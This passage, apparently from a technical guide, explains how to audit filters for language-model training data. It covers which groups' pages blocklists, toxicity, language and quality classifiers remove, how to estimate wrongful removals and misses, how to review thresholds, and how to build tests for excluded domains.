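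Lucy and colleagues found that every filter removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' pages. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Even within the same topic, nearly all the filters were more likely to remove organisations' pages.

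The language filters differed most by region. CLD2, a language detector from Google, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from an Eastern Asian site as one from a Northern European site. That ratio comes from a simulated threshold that removed the lowest-scoring 5.2% of pages, because tied scores prevented a cut at 10%. Developers who used a looser threshold would have removed fewer pages, possibly with a different ratio.

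The researchers found two reasons for low English scores. Detectors mistook English text for another language when it contained many names of products, people or places, and some pages actually contained two languages, such as an English text with a Chinese translation below it. The sample left out any page that another detector, fastText, had scored at 0.5 or below. This excluded the English pages with the lowest scores, so the true regional gap may be larger.

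A country's filter scores were not significantly linked to its national income, so it would be wrong to describe the regional results as a bias towards rich countries.

All these results are for one filter at a time, so they can't be multiplied together to predict the outcome of a whole pipeline.

Hong and colleagues found a regional pattern in the image data too. The CLIP filter kept 48% of the pairs with English captions, compared with 30% of all pairs. The next-highest rates were for languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French. This is unsurprising for a model trained on English captions, but it means a multilingual collection filtered with CLIP will be less multilingual than the web it came from.

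### What blocklists and toxicity filters remove

C4, a web corpus from 2019, excludes any page containing a word on a blocklist that was originally used to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million.

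Researchers grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, religion or infant care.

They also searched for 22 kinds of identity term, and pages that mentioned sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. They measured this with pointwise mutual information, which divides the removal rate for pages with the term by the overall removal rate and takes the logarithm of the result. In a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of that sample therefore contained the kind of material the list was meant to catch, though the sample is small.

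To study dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The model assigned each document to the most likely of four varieties of English.

| Variety | Removed by the blocklist | Ratio to White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 6.8 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 5.2 |
| Other | 7.2% | 1.2 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 1 |

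African American English made up only 0.07% of the finished corpus. Applying the share formula in reverse gives a share of about 0.11% before the blocklist. Dropping the blocklist would therefore restore much of the text it removed but leave the dialect extremely scarce. Most of the shortage came from something earlier, such as the choice of sources, another filter or the tweet-based labels.

Document counts also understate how much text the blocklist cut. It removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the deleted documents were on average more than three times as long as the surviving ones. This is expected, since a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. If one group writes longer pages than another, it will lose more of them to a blocklist even if both use the listed words equally often.

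Stranisci and Hardmeier measured whose names filters remove, rather than whose writing. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from a 2024 crawl and matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify. They sorted the mentions by the person's gender and origin, using "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for certain minorities in Western countries. The table shows the share of mentions that each of seven filters removed.

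| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
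| Quality classifier, pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men of the same origin, except that Perspective removed mentions of post-colonial women and men at the same rate. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women more than four times as often as mentions of Western men. Because of the Perspective result, their claim that these filters always affect women most is slightly too strong.

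These filters remove so little text, however, that they change women's share of the data only slightly. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 blocklist, the harshest of the five. The Reddit-based quality classifier would have raised their share to 24.7%. Applying both filters would probably leave women with a larger share of the mentions than in the raw text, but many fewer mentions in total. Stranisci and Hardmeier warn against treating the quality classifiers' results as a side effect of removing harmful text, since those classifiers kept most of the sentences that the other filters flagged.

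### Separating topic from group

A group can have a high removal rate because of what its members write about. In AboutMe, 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a single cluster about equipment and production, which contained only 2.4% of all sites. CLD2 removed 13% of that cluster and about 5% of everything else. If removal depended only on whether a site was in this cluster, CLD2 would have removed 0.29 × 13% + 0.71 × 5%, or about 7.3%, of the Eastern Asian sites. That is roughly 1.5 times the rate for the other topics, so the cluster can explain only part of the 2.4-fold difference.

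A difference in topic mix can also hide a difference in how much text two groups lose. Suppose a filter removes 20% of legal pages and 50% of shop pages from one region, and 25% and 60% from another. If the first region's pages are half legal and half shop, it loses 35% overall. If the second region's pages are 80% legal and 20% shop, it loses 32%. The second region has the lower overall rate even though it loses a larger share of its pages in both topics.

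With two topics, an auditor can compare the regions within each one. With 50 topics and several other labels, many combinations will have too few pages to compare, so a regression is more practical. It estimates how the outcome changes with one label while the others stay fixed. Lucy and colleagues predicted each filter's score from topic, continent, author type, page length and whether the site came from a mainly English-speaking country. Topic often mattered more than the other labels, especially for the quality classifiers. But all four language detectors still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after the regression adjusted for topic.

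They had scores to predict, so they could use ordinary linear regression. If the outcome is whether a filter removed the page, logistic regression is the usual choice. It produces odds ratios, which exaggerate the ratio of removal rates when removal is common. In the CLIP example, the odds ratio is 1.15, while the ratio of removal rates is 1.04. To avoid confusion, the auditor can use the fitted model to predict each group's removal rate for the same mix of topics.

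In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) reduced the topic problem by choosing a single kind of publication. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and scored them with a reconstruction of GPT-3's quality classifier, which compared web pages with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. They studied the scores, which ranged from 0 to 1, but did not estimate how many articles a filter would have removed.

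Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher on average. With the other factors held fixed, a school in a wholly rural county scored about 7 percentage points below one in a wholly urban county. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a 1-point rise in score, as was a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

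Subject matter had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The regression on schools did not include topic, so some of the rural gap could come from rural newspapers running more articles that might score badly at any school, such as interviews with departing seniors.

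The same researchers scored 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign learners. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on whether ideas matter more than facts averaged 0.04. The correlation between these scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12. These results are a good reason to suspect topic as the cause first when two groups have different quality scores.

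Regression is less helpful when the labels are correlated. When Gururangan and colleagues added each county's Republican vote share to their model, the estimated rural gap fell from about 7 points to 2 and was no longer significant. Rural counties tend to vote Republican, so the model couldn't cleanly separate the two effects. The researchers left vote share out of their main analysis because they thought wealth and geography were more plausible influences on students' writing than their parents' politics. That seems reasonable, but they couldn't test this judgement about causes with their data. An auditor should report the results with and without the disputed variable.

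Adjusting for topic also isn't always right. If rural students write about their own towns and the filter removes those articles, the model trains on less rural writing, whatever the reason. The unadjusted rate measures that loss, and the adjusted rate shows whether changing how the filter treats topics would be enough to fix it. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's results, "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, though it was not among the five most common before filtering. The filters may have done what their developers wanted there, but the unadjusted gender gap would still be real.

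### How labelling errors distort the results

Random labelling errors usually make groups look more alike than they are, and the effect is strongest for rare groups. Suppose 1% of pages are in a certain dialect, and a filter removes 40% of them and 10% of all other pages. A classifier correctly labels 90% of the dialect pages and mislabels 1% of the others as dialect. Out of 10,000 pages, it labels 189 as dialect, and 99 of those are mistakes. The measured removal rate for dialect pages is then 24%, which is 2.4 times the rate for other pages, when the true rate is four times as high.

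The auditor can correct for this by reading a random sample of the labelled pages. If 48% of the labels are right, and the mislabelled pages are removed at the same 10% rate as other pages, the true removal rate is (24% − 0.52 × 10%) ÷ 0.48, or about 40%.

Dialect labelling errors can create or inflate a difference in removal rates if they are related to the filter. The C4 blocklist includes a reclaimed slur that Dodge and colleagues discuss as less offensive when Black speakers use it. A dialect model that relies on vocabulary may treat that word as evidence of African American English. The same word could then cause a page to be both labelled as African American English and removed, which would push up the 42% removal rate. An auditor could test this by masking every blocklisted word before labelling the pages. Having people check the labels on ordinary web pages would also help, since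 the model was trained on tweets.

One of the labelling methods that Hong and colleagues used had a similar weakness. It used CLIP to match each face to portraits of people who had stated their own gender and race, so the same model did both the labelling and the filtering. The separate results from the face-analysis software are therefore useful, although such software has its own errors and labels everyone as male or female.

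Keyword labels can also fail simply because a word has more than one meaning. Hong and colleagues searched the captions for "black" and "white" as racial terms, but most of the matches they checked described clothes, so they dropped both words from the analysis.

Labels can also be missing for a whole part of a group. Wikidata has more entries for men and for Westerners, and most people have no entry, so Stranisci and Hardmeier's rates apply mainly to well-known people. A filter could treat famous women and private individuals quite differently. To study private individuals, an auditor would have to label mentions of them by hand.

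## Checking whether removals and thresholds were right

A high removal rate doesn't show that a filter made mistakes. If a toxicity filter removes 40% of a forum, 40% of the posts may really be abusive. To find out, somebody has to read documents and compare the filter's decisions with their own.

A filter makes a wrongful removal when it removes a document it should have kept, and a miss when it keeps one it should have removed. Researchers usually report precision, the share of removed documents that deserved removal, and recall, the share of documents deserving removal that the filter removed. A precision of 70% means that 30% of the removals were wrongful, and a recall of 70% means that the filter missed 30% of the documents it should have removed.

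### Wrongful removals

Wrongful removals are the easier error to estimate, because an auditor can draw a random sample from the removal log and judge each item. *mOSCAR* (2024) describes a corpus of illustrated web pages in 163 languages. Its developers checked 1,000 images removed by their filter for sexual content and judged 63.4% unsuitable, which puts wrongful removals at about 37%, give or take 3 percentage points. But the pipeline deletes a whole document if one image fails, so some of the harmless images may have been removed because they shared a page with an explicit one. The log should record whether each image failed the filter itself or was removed with its page, since a better classifier would not prevent the second kind of removal.

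The developers also read 1,000 English and 1,000 French pages that their list of toxic words had removed, and report that 568 had toxic content. Precision was 57% if that is the count for each language, or 28% if it is the total for both. An audit should give the counts for each language separately.

Two reviewers should independently judge each item against a written criterion based on the filter's stated purpose, without seeing the filter's scores. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) used this approach to study the removal of training problems that overlap with test questions. Its two reviewers agreed on 531 of 594 pairs of problems (89.4%), and a third review settled the rest. Reviewers would probably agree less often about whether a page is toxic.

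Error rates measured in one language may not hold in another. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier that scores pages for educational value, was trained on English text. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that it has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) of 0.48 on Portuguese pages, compared with 0.77 for a classifier made for Portuguese. GPT-4o produced the reference scores, so these figures measure agreement with another model.

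### Misses

To find misses, reviewers have to read documents that the filter kept. This takes a lot of reading if the target is rare. Suppose they read a random sample of 3,000 kept documents and find nothing bad. If a share *p* of the kept documents were bad, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of roughly 3 ÷ *n*, or 0.1% for 3,000 documents. If the filter kept a billion documents, a million of them could still be bad. To lower that bound to a thousand, the reviewers would have to read three million documents and find nothing.

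*mOSCAR* also checked 1,000 of the remaining images and found none unsuitable. This puts the upper bound on the unsuitable share at 0.3%, or about 3.4 million of the corpus's 1.15 billion images. The filter had removed 0.5% of all images, and 63.4% of those were unsuitable, or 0.32% of all images. The check is therefore consistent with the filter having missed anywhere from none to almost half of the unsuitable images.

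*DEMUN* (2026) reports the same difficulty in searching large collections of page images for music notation. A first program flagged about 100,000 of 4 million images, and about 1,500 of those contained music. Counting the misses directly would have meant labelling all 4 million, so the researchers retrained the program with a different random seed and found that it missed 1–2% of the known examples. This measures only the random part of the error, because a style of notation that the program always misses would not be among the known examples. A two-stage filter for hazardous biology would also leave consistent misses undetected if the second stage checks only what the first has flagged.

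A filter's misses are easier to find with a different kind of tool. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) tested C4, a corpus its developers had already filtered with a blocklist. A second word list found only 47 mentions in one of its categories of offensive terms, but a classifier marked 5.75% of the documents as toxic. A word list is a poor test of another word list because both overlook abuse that contains no rude words. The 5.75% is not a miss rate, because the classifier marked a document as toxic if it flagged any sentence, which gave long documents many chances of a false alarm. People would have to read a sample of the flagged documents to find the real misses.

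### Stratified samples

Reviewers can save time by dividing the documents into groups, called strata, and reading more from those where they expect errors. They then have to weight each stratum's results by its size. Here is an invented example for a billion kept documents.

| Stratum | Documents | Read | Misses found | Estimated misses in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score close to the threshold | 10 million | 500 | 50 (10%) | 1 million |
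| All others | 990 million | 500 | 1 (0.2%) | 2 million |

The reviewers found 51 misses in 1,000 documents, or 5.1%, but the weighted estimate is 3 million in a billion, or 0.3%. Two-thirds of that estimate comes from a single document, so the reviewers should read more from the larger stratum next.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of rules for detecting security threats, weighted its results this way. A reviewer labelled 60 changes that the study's detector had flagged and 15 from each of four groups it had not flagged. The reviewer saw the items in random order and without the programmers' explanations, which could have influenced the labels. Because the sample from each unflagged group had only 15 items, a group with no misses in its sample could still have a miss rate of 18%.

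*RARE* (2026) shows how much the weights can matter. Reviewers checked 120 items that one of its filters for test questions had rejected and 120 that it had passed. They found 77 bad items, of which the filter had rejected 69, so its recall in the sample was 89.6%. If the filter rejected only 10% of all items, and the same shares of rejected and passed items were bad, its overall recall would be about 49%, because the passed items, which contain all the misses, would make up 90% of the total.

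### Reviewing a threshold

A threshold review can start with a graph of the share of documents the filter would remove at each threshold, with a line for each domain. If the lines for two domains separate sharply near the chosen threshold, a small change would alter whose text the filter removes, and the developers should be able to explain why they chose that exact value. Soldaini and colleagues made such a graph for their toxicity classifier, using comments from Reddit communities devoted to particular countries. They also tested their language filter on spoken and written English from nine countries, and most documents still counted as English at a threshold of 0.90. One threshold may not suit every language, and *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes separate thresholds for each. For five languages, it also gives the share of documents each filter would remove on its own.

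In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) scored 20,000 documents from each of 26 subjects with the FineWeb-Edu filter. At the usual thresholds of 3 or 4 out of 5, some subjects were clearly over-represented. Science scored among the highest, as expected from an educational filter, so over-representation alone can't show that the filter is wrong.

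The next step is to read documents from just either side of the threshold, mixed together and without their scores. Suppose a filter removes 10 million documents with 90% precision, but its precision is only 30% among the million closest to the threshold. Moving the threshold past that million would restore 700,000 good documents, which is 70% of the wrongful removals, and let in 300,000 bad ones. Reading can also justify a stricter threshold. *StreamingQA* (2022), a benchmark based on news, also removed the questions in a band of scores next to its toxicity threshold, then estimated from a sample of 1,000 that 0.5% of the questions were still toxic.

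Reflection AI points out that if scores also determine how often a document is repeated, the classifier has to rank documents reliably across the full range of scores. In that case, an auditor should sample documents from every score tier.

An auditor can also change a document's style and see whether the filter's decision changes. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. At a threshold of 3, three educational classifiers rejected the original but accepted the rewrite for between 5% and 7% of the pages. Some of the higher scores may be deserved, since a rewrite can make an explanation clearer. But a page's chance of being kept still seems to depend partly on how closely it resembles an encyclopedia.

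The researchers traced part of the problem to the scores that such classifiers learn from. Three students rated each of 100 pages, following the same instructions as a language model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had chosen the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

Comparing filters built for the same purpose shows which documents are worth reading. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2024) compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a quality classifier trained on instructions and popular explanations from Reddit. At least one of the two classifiers rated 11.4 million documents in one Common Crawl snapshot as high quality, but both did so for only 10.1% of those documents. The term "educational" is also loosely defined. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), six separate measures of educational value together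 explained only about 23% of the variation in FineWeb-Edu scores. For toxicity classifiers, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier had flagged as harmful.

When two filters disagree about a document, at least one is wrong by any given standard, but agreement doesn't prove that both are right. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a toxicity classifier whose developers evaluated it by its correlation with Perspective on 50,000 documents. A classifier that made all the same mistakes as Perspective would score very well on that test.

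### Good text that simple rules discard

Su and colleagues at NVIDIA used a classifier to check rule-based filters. They extracted 1,804 billion tokens from 13 Common Crawl snapshots, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated 127 billion of them as high quality. They then applied common rules about form and a filter that removes unpredictable text. Of the highly rated tokens, 104 billion survived, a loss of 18.1%. The totals imply that the filters removed 23.9% of everything else, so they hardly distinguished between text the classifier rated highly and the rest.

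This shows only that the filters and the classifier disagree. To find out whether the removed text was useful, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects.

| Text that the filters were applied to | MMLU | Average of the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| None | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| Only text without a high rating | 57.5 | 60.6 |

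Exempting highly rated text from the filters raised the MMLU score by 3.4 points and lowered the average of the other tests by 0.3. This is good evidence that the filters had been removing text that helps with academic questions. It is weaker evidence about anything else, because MMLU tests the kind of knowledge an educational classifier selects for. NVIDIA kept the new approach and, according to *Nemotron-H* (2025), applies the filters only to web text in the low, medium-low and medium quality groups.

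Quality classifiers are unreliable on text unlike their training data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's classifiers gave high scores to some uninformative translated pages, such as adverts and everyday conversations. The developers noticed only after training had begun. Reading a few hundred of the highest-scoring translations beforehand would probably have revealed the problem. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which uses ten similar classifiers, warns that their quality scores are only a proxy for benchmark performance.

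### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared automated decisions with human ones. They took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and identified sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. They ran four pretraining filters on these sentences: the Hatebase list of slurs, the C4 blocklist, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also ran three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, an academic safety classifier.

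The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard scored only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The C4 blocklist scored between 0.25 and 0.50 with the guardrails, and the other three filters agreed with them only weakly. So the guardrails agreed more with the blocklist, a far less sophisticated list of sexual words, than with the toxicity classifiers.

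The guardrails also marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Most of Llama Guard's verdicts on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was designed to detect, so it would be unfair to count them as misses. MD-Judge put 2,948 of the unflagged sentences in a category that covers toxicity. These are more likely to be misses, though people would need to confirm them.

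The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged. For Qwen3Guard, it includes sentences that the model called "controversial".

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| C4 blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
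| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The blocklist and all three guardrails flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often. The paper concludes that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups, but Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

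The choice of sentences is a bigger problem. According to the paper, the rates come from sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't show how often a system flags a group in ordinary text. Suppose the blocklist flags 5% of all sentences about either group. The other filters flag another 5% of the sentences about cisgender people, but only another 1.5% of those about transgender people. Among the flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate would be 50% for cisgender people and 77% for transgender people, even though it flagged both groups equally often in the full text. The guardrail rates could also be distorted if most of the transgender mentions were in the set because of sexual words and the cisgender ones were there because of other words.

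The published numbers don't quite fit this description either. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for a group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%. The paper also gives a combined total of 308,308 sentences, but its sets of 72,659 flagged and 257,210 unflagged sentences add up to 329,869. The analyses may have used different thresholds or overlapping sets. An auditor would need to resolve this before relying on the exact rates.

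The finding about women has some outside support. Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier study of the same snapshot counted every mention and also found that the blocklist removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. No such check exists for transgender people. The remedy would be to label identities in the unflagged sentences too and calculate the rates over a random sample of all sentences.

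For the human comparison, two linguistics students judged 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. There are several reasons to doubt that these figures hold for whole corpora, where they would mean that nearly nine in ten removals are wrongful.

The students agreed on 85% of their decisions, with a kappa of 0.46. They split on 75 sentences and, if both marked similar numbers for removal, agreed to remove about 46. On that assumption, around 76% of all the sentences had two votes to keep, and 91% had at least one. The headline figures therefore depend heavily on how the researchers counted the splits. The researchers say two annotators are enough to show that people often disagree with the systems, but too few to represent how different cultures judge harm.

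The sample also deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% can't describe everything the filters flagged until someone weights each pattern of agreement by how common it is in the full set. Weighting could raise or lower the figure, because people might keep most of the sentences that only one system flagged, and those could be more or less common in the full set than in the sample.

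The students also judged single sentences, while most pipelines remove whole documents. A harmless sentence may come from an abusive page, or a rude one from a long and useful article. The C4 blocklist deletes a page for a single word. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes a milder rule used for MADLAD-400, which removes a document if more than 20% of its sentences have questionable features. Judging single sentences is a better test of Dolma's toxicity filter, which works at the sentence level. Reviewers should generally see whatever unit the filter removes.

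### Who decides what counts as wrongful

Stranisci and colleagues also asked the students what harm could result from keeping or removing each text. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, and the table shows the number of sentences in each main category.

| Subject | Harm of keeping | Harm of removing |
|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treating sex workers as commodities (41) | Making sex workers less visible (22) |
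| Race | Racialised objectification (32) | Less representation of a group (37) |
| Politics | Slanted framing (17) | Loss of a political viewpoint (54) |
| Risk | Encouraging risky behaviour (35) | Loss of practical information (76) |
| Hate | Hate speech and discrimination (14) | Loss of first-person testimony (16) |

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone read more carefully. The students marked an advert for webcam performers for removal because it objectified sex workers, but wanted to keep an advert for escorts because some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Other cases are easier to judge, such as the sentence about how to examine a wart that Dolma's classifier flagged. It is hard to think of a reason to remove it.

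A threshold also reflects a view about which error is worse. If a score is a reliable probability of harm, the threshold that minimizes expected loss is the loss from removing a harmless page divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from keeping a harmful page. A developer who thinks keeping a harmful page is nine times as bad as removing a harmless one should remove anything with a probability above 10%. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that Perspective's documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the user's goals. Under this formula, a threshold of 0.3 implies that keeping a toxic page is more than twice as bad as removing a harmless one, while 0.9 implies that removing the harmless page is nine times as bad as keeping the toxic one.

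Some developers openly choose to remove too much rather than too little. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) says that its blocklist includes many harmless sites because the team prioritised reducing harmful behaviour in trained models. The *mOSCAR* developers made the same choice and acknowledged that they might lose text from communities that use explicit words in a non-sexual way. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text at all, because they argue that models trained on the filtered text will work poorly on text by and about minorities. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to consult the affected groups about how the data represents them.

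Another option is to base the decision on test results. Su and colleagues divided their corpus into 20 bands by classifier score, continued training a partly trained model on each band, and grouped the bands by the model's average performance on nine tasks. This replaces opinion with measurement, but removing every first-person account of sex work would probably not change performance on any of the nine tasks.

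Developers have the strongest claim to say what a filter is for, but they lose little when it removes other people's writing. An auditor can therefore report two counts of wrongful removals, one judged against the developers' written purpose and one judged by reviewers from the groups that lose the most text, along with the number of split decisions for each. If both reviews find a removal wrongful, the filter needs fixing. If only the reviewers from the affected groups do, the developers should explain in the decision record why they still want to remove the text.

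## Building tests for the excluded domains

Wrongly removing data doesn't always leave a gap in the model. To find out whether it did, an auditor has to test the trained model in the affected domains. Standard benchmarks seldom help much, so the auditor usually has to build new tests.

### Why standard benchmarks miss the gaps

Developers often choose filters by benchmark results, so if no benchmark covers local history, a filter that deletes it scores no worse. It may even score better by making room for text that resembles the benchmarks.

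Li and colleagues compared HTML extractors and found that 61% of the surviving pages came through only one extractor. Yet models trained on the different extractors' output had average scores within 1.4 points of one another on the standard suite of language tests. When they trained a smaller model three times on the same extractor's output, its average varied by 1.9 points.

On questions about Wikipedia tables, the best extractor beat the worst by an average of 10.3 points across seven table layouts. The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet*, a news report on the study, gives the lead as up to 15 points, which is the largest gap for any single layout. The average is the safer figure, because the largest of several noisy results is usually an overestimate.

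Even the average is fairly uncertain. The test had only 100 questions, each in seven layouts, and seven versions of one question give much less information than seven different questions. The choice of questions alone could shift the 8.2-point gap between the top two extractors by as much as 7 points in either direction. The researchers also trained most of the larger models only once. But a lucky training run is unlikely to explain the gap, which was 7.9 points when they halved the share of table pages in the training data and 9.0 when they raised it to 50%.

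The same paper compares two existing models, DCLM-7B-8k and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They scored 56.0 and 56.5 on the standard suite, but 5.0 and 29.3 on the table questions. The models differ in many ways, so extraction may not explain the gap, but anyone comparing them only on the standard suite would have missed it.

A suitable benchmark can also miss a gap if the model is too weak. Li and colleagues trained one model without any extra table pages, and it did almost as badly on the table questions as the model given pages from the worst extractor. If they had not added extra table pages for the other models, all three extractors might have looked equally bad.

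The differences for program code were smaller. The researchers continued training an existing model on a mixture that included web pages with code, and it scored 25.0, 24.0 or 21.4 on programming problems, depending on the extractor. When they replaced those pages with ordinary web text, it scored 22.5. The worst extractor often deletes the code and keeps the prose around it, which may be why its pages helped slightly less than ordinary text. But in models trained from scratch, ordinary web text beat the code pages with every extractor.

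Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, studied why some corpora do better than others on particular benchmarks. They measured how closely a corpus matches a benchmark's wording:

**cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)**

Q(w) is the word's share of the benchmark and P(w) is its share of the corpus. A word that makes up one in 1,024 words of the corpus contributes 10 bits, weighted by its share of the benchmark. If a filter doubles the word's share of the corpus, the word contributes 9 bits, with the same weighting. A lower total means a closer match between the corpus and the benchmark.

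The researchers trained models on C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. For the largest models, ranking the corpora by wording gave the same order as ranking them by score on all eight benchmarks shown. FineWeb-Edu, filtered by an educational classifier, came first on science exams. C4, an older corpus without such a filter, did better than FineWeb-Edu on tests of everyday common sense. The corpora also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that wording caused the differences in score.

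Kim and colleagues then ranked the documents in FineWeb-Edu by how well they matched the wording of seven benchmarks, kept the top 20%, and trained models on the same number of tokens as before. In the smaller models, the average score on those seven benchmarks rose from 59.1 to 61.9. The average on four other benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 43.4, which is within the variation between runs.

Selecting text worded like a benchmark raises a model's score on that benchmark but does little for its scores on others. The researchers built their own filter using the benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show that existing quality filters favour such text. The comparison of corpora suggests that educational filters may favour text worded like science exams. The measure ignores word order, and it failed to predict how the corpora ranked on grammar, arithmetic and non-English benchmarks.

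An auditor could use the same measure to vet a proposed benchmark. If the benchmark's wording is much closer to the text the pipeline kept than to the text it removed, the benchmark probably doesn't test the excluded domain. An auditor can compare one benchmark's totals across corpora, but can't compare totals across benchmarks, because some benchmarks have a more varied vocabulary than others.

### Choosing domains and setting text aside

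The removal log shows which domains lost the most text, and the auditor can rank them by that and by how likely people are to ask the model about them. The amount left also matters, since a subject can lose 80% of its pages and still have billions of words. This is an invented ranking:

| Domain | Text removed | Tokens left | Likely use | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tables | 70% | 2 billion | Daily, in office work | High |
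| Sexual health advice | 45% | 300 million | Frequent, often private | High |
| Parish council minutes | 60% | 5 million | Occasional | Medium |
| Product listings | 80% | 40 billion | Rare | Low |

To judge likely use, the auditor should look at records of what people ask the model and also ask the groups that lost the most text what they would want from it. The records alone can miss those needs because people stop asking about subjects on which a model is useless.

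The developers should set aside test documents from each chosen domain before training, even though the filter already removed them. Copies may survive on other sites, and the developers may later restore the domain to repair a gap. If they train an unfiltered model for comparison, it would otherwise learn from the test documents. The safest approach is to set aside whole websites, then search all the training data for long sequences of words that also appear in the test documents.

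Kim and colleagues ran such a search with sequences of 13 words. In most of their benchmarks, under 0.3% of items had matches, but in one reading test, 11% had matches in the FineWeb-Edu sample. When they removed the overlapping documents from DCLM and repeated the selection and training, the gain from choosing benchmark-like text fell from 4.1 points to 3.4.

The test set should contain only documents that reviewers judged worth keeping, because it doesn't matter if a model predicts spam badly. The documents should also be sorted by subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data and tested the resulting models on medical and non-medical articles. Before testing, they used a language model to remove misfiled articles from both sets.

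If the pipeline's extractor deletes tables, test documents that have passed through it won't contain tables either. Li and colleagues avoided this by selecting their table pages from the raw HTML, before running any extractor. For a source the developers never collected, the auditor has to gather new documents, with permission where necessary.

### Matching each domain to a control

A low score may only mean that a subject is hard, so the auditor needs a control domain that the filter left largely untouched and that is similar in difficulty, style and amount of text on the web. For sexual health advice, the control could be dental advice.

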